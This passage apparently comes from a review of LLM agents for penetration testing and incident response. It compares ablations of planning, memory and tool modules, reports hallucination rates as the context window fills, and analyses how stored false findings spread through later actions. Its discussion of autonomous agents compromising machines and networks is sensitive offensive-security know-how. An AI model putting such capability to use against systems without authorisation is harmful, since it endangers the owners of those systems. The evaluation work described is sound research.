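H is the LLM's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other lines of attack. E is the strength of the evidence so far, C is the share of the model's context window (the text it can process at once) already in use, and S is the success rate of earlier attempts. The agent gathers more information when the score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent gives up on that line of attack. The memory stores facts such as machines and passwords in a database outside the prompt, and adds only the relevant ones to the prompt at each step.

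The ablation adds the parts one after another, using GPT-5.2:

| Version | 104 web challenges solved | 13 machines taken over | 5 computers on a company-style network taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools added 14 points on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, but nothing on the company network, where an attack needs five to ten connected steps. Planning and memory, added after the tools, each let the agent compromise one more computer on the network. This pattern fits the analysis of failures, but each gain is only one computer out of five.

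Deng and colleagues added the parts in one fixed order, so the table can't show how much the planner and the memory depend on each other. The complete agent averaged 83% on the web challenges over three runs, so the 85% in the table appears to be its best run. Reporting the best run favours whichever version's scores vary most between runs.

The planner can also make the agent give up on an approach too soon. The complete agent took over 12 of the 13 machines, and the remaining one used an undocumented communication protocol. After three failed attempts on that machine, the difficulty score was high enough that the planner dropped the right approach. In tuning tests, the planner wrongly dropped 2.8% of approaches with the chosen settings and 8.4% with settings that made it give up sooner. Dropping a workable approach is a planning error, but it can happen without any hallucination.

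### Invented results in longer prompts

A smaller experiment in the appendix comes closer to measuring how memory affects hallucination. Deng and colleagues gave 50 penetration-testing instructions, each with one clearly correct response, to three models from 2024. They filled between 10% and 90% of the context window with tool output and session histories from other runs, and tested each combination three times.

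Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. Of the failures beyond 40%, 42% came from ignoring earlier information, 31% were invented tool outputs, and 27% were plausible but wrong commands.

If that mix was the same at every level, the models invented tool output in about 7% of responses at 60% full and 12% at 80% full. At 40% full, all failures together came to about 6%. An agent whose memory keeps everything could therefore hallucinate more as an investigation goes on. APT-Agent's memory tests are consistent with this, since that agent repeated far more commands with its full history than with a compact record.

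Newer models may cope better with long prompts. The 40% mark is also a crude guide, because 40% of the context window is about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiment also varied irrelevant material, whereas a real memory module adds text that is meant to be useful.

### Where the studies agree

| Study | What changed | Effect on the task | Effect on hallucination |
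|---|---|---|---|
| Hammar and colleagues, 2025 | Removed lookahead | Recovery time rose from 13.5 to 20.9 | Not in the ablation. In a separate test on 30 actions, the rate fell as lookahead compared more candidates |
| Hammar and colleagues, 2026 | Removed abstention | Not stated | Rate per action rose from 2% to 6% |
| Hammar and colleagues, 2026 | Removed lookahead and feedback | Completion time rose from 12 to 21 | Not stated |
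| Tsegai and colleagues | Removed the Judge | F1 fell from 0.952 to 0.895 | Not measured |
| Deng and colleagues | Added memory last | Web challenges solved rose from 77% to 85% | Not measured |
| Deng and colleagues | Filled more of the context window | Accuracy fell from 94% to 61% | Invented tool output made up 31% of failures past the 40% mark |

Both teams that tested planning found that it improved results, and the benefit seems to grow with the complexity of the attack. Lookahead saved 11 steps on the Austrian recordings, which contain multi-stage attacks, but only about 3 on the malware dataset and CIC-IDS-2017. In Deng and colleagues' tests, better tools resolved 68% of failures on the short web challenges, but 79% of failures on the company network persisted.

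The benefit of a module also depends on the model. Deng and colleagues compared five older agents on the web challenges, where the agents scored 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. Many of the agents' modules compensated for weaknesses that the newer model no longer had. PentestGPT v2 still beat the best of four older agents by 24 points with GPT-5.2, so stronger models don't make every module redundant. But an ablation on a 2025 model is weak evidence about an agent that runs on a late-2026 model.

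There is much less evidence on hallucination itself. The results for planning and abstention both come from one team using one small model. The team defines hallucination broadly, based on progress towards recovery, so a planner could lower the measured hallucination rate by choosing more useful actions, even if the model invents things just as often.

### When memory spreads a false finding

Lin and colleagues list memory errors as one of five types of agent hallucination. A memory module can make a single error worse by storing it and feeding it back to the model.

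Suppose an agent without memory hallucinates in 4% of its actions because it forgets its earlier findings. Adding a memory module cuts the rate of new hallucinations to 2%, but the module also stores those hallucinations. Once the memory holds a false finding, each later action has a 25% chance of relying on that finding.

| | 12 actions, no memory | 12 actions, memory | 30 actions, no memory | 30 actions, memory |
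|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated actions | 4% | 4.5% | 4% | 7.9% |
| Episodes with at least one | 39% | 22% | 71% | 45% |

Memory makes the rate per action worse and the rate per episode better, because the errors cluster in fewer episodes.

Labelling could miss hallucinations that the agent has stored in memory. Suppose the agent invents a connection between two servers, stores it, and isolates the second server ten steps later. A labeller who sees only the prompt for that last step will find the connection there and mark the action as supported. If this happened every time, the measured rate with memory would be 2%, half the rate without memory, although the true rate is higher. To catch these cases, the labeller has to trace each remembered fact back to the search result it came from.

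Some designs make this easier. In AIDA, ordinary software writes the search results to the ledger, so an LLM can't add invented ones. PentestGPT v2 links every stored fact to the step where the agent discovered it. But it also uses an LLM to summarise older material as the prompt fills up, and a summary can introduce a false statement. The agent could also record a defender's decoy service in its database as a genuine weakness, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it has little protection against such decoys.

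### When planning favours a hallucinated action

Lin and colleagues describe plans that leave out a necessary step, add an irrelevant one or put steps in the wrong order. Lookahead can add another problem because it picks the action with the best predicted result, and that prediction may be hallucinated. Suppose an agent has three candidate actions. Two are useful, and the LLM correctly predicts that five steps will remain after either one. The third patches a vulnerability that doesn't exist, but the LLM wrongly predicts that the patch will complete a stage and leave only four steps. An agent using lookahead would pick the useless patch every time, while one choosing at random would pick it a third of the time.

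The 2025 system from Hammar and colleagues also writes its plan without observing any results. After each action, the LLM predicts which stages are now complete, and the next step builds on that prediction. If it wrongly predicts that isolating one server has contained the attack, the rest of the plan proceeds as though the attacker were gone. The wrong prediction acts like a false finding in memory. Lookahead still shortened recovery on average in the ablation, so the time lost to these failures must have been less than the time lookahead saved on those incidents.

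An evaluator could directly measure how far a false finding spreads by adding one false but plausible note to the agent's memory at a chosen step, running the rest of the episode with and without the note, and counting how many later actions rely on it. Some runs should also include a search result that contradicts the note, to test whether the agent corrects its memory.
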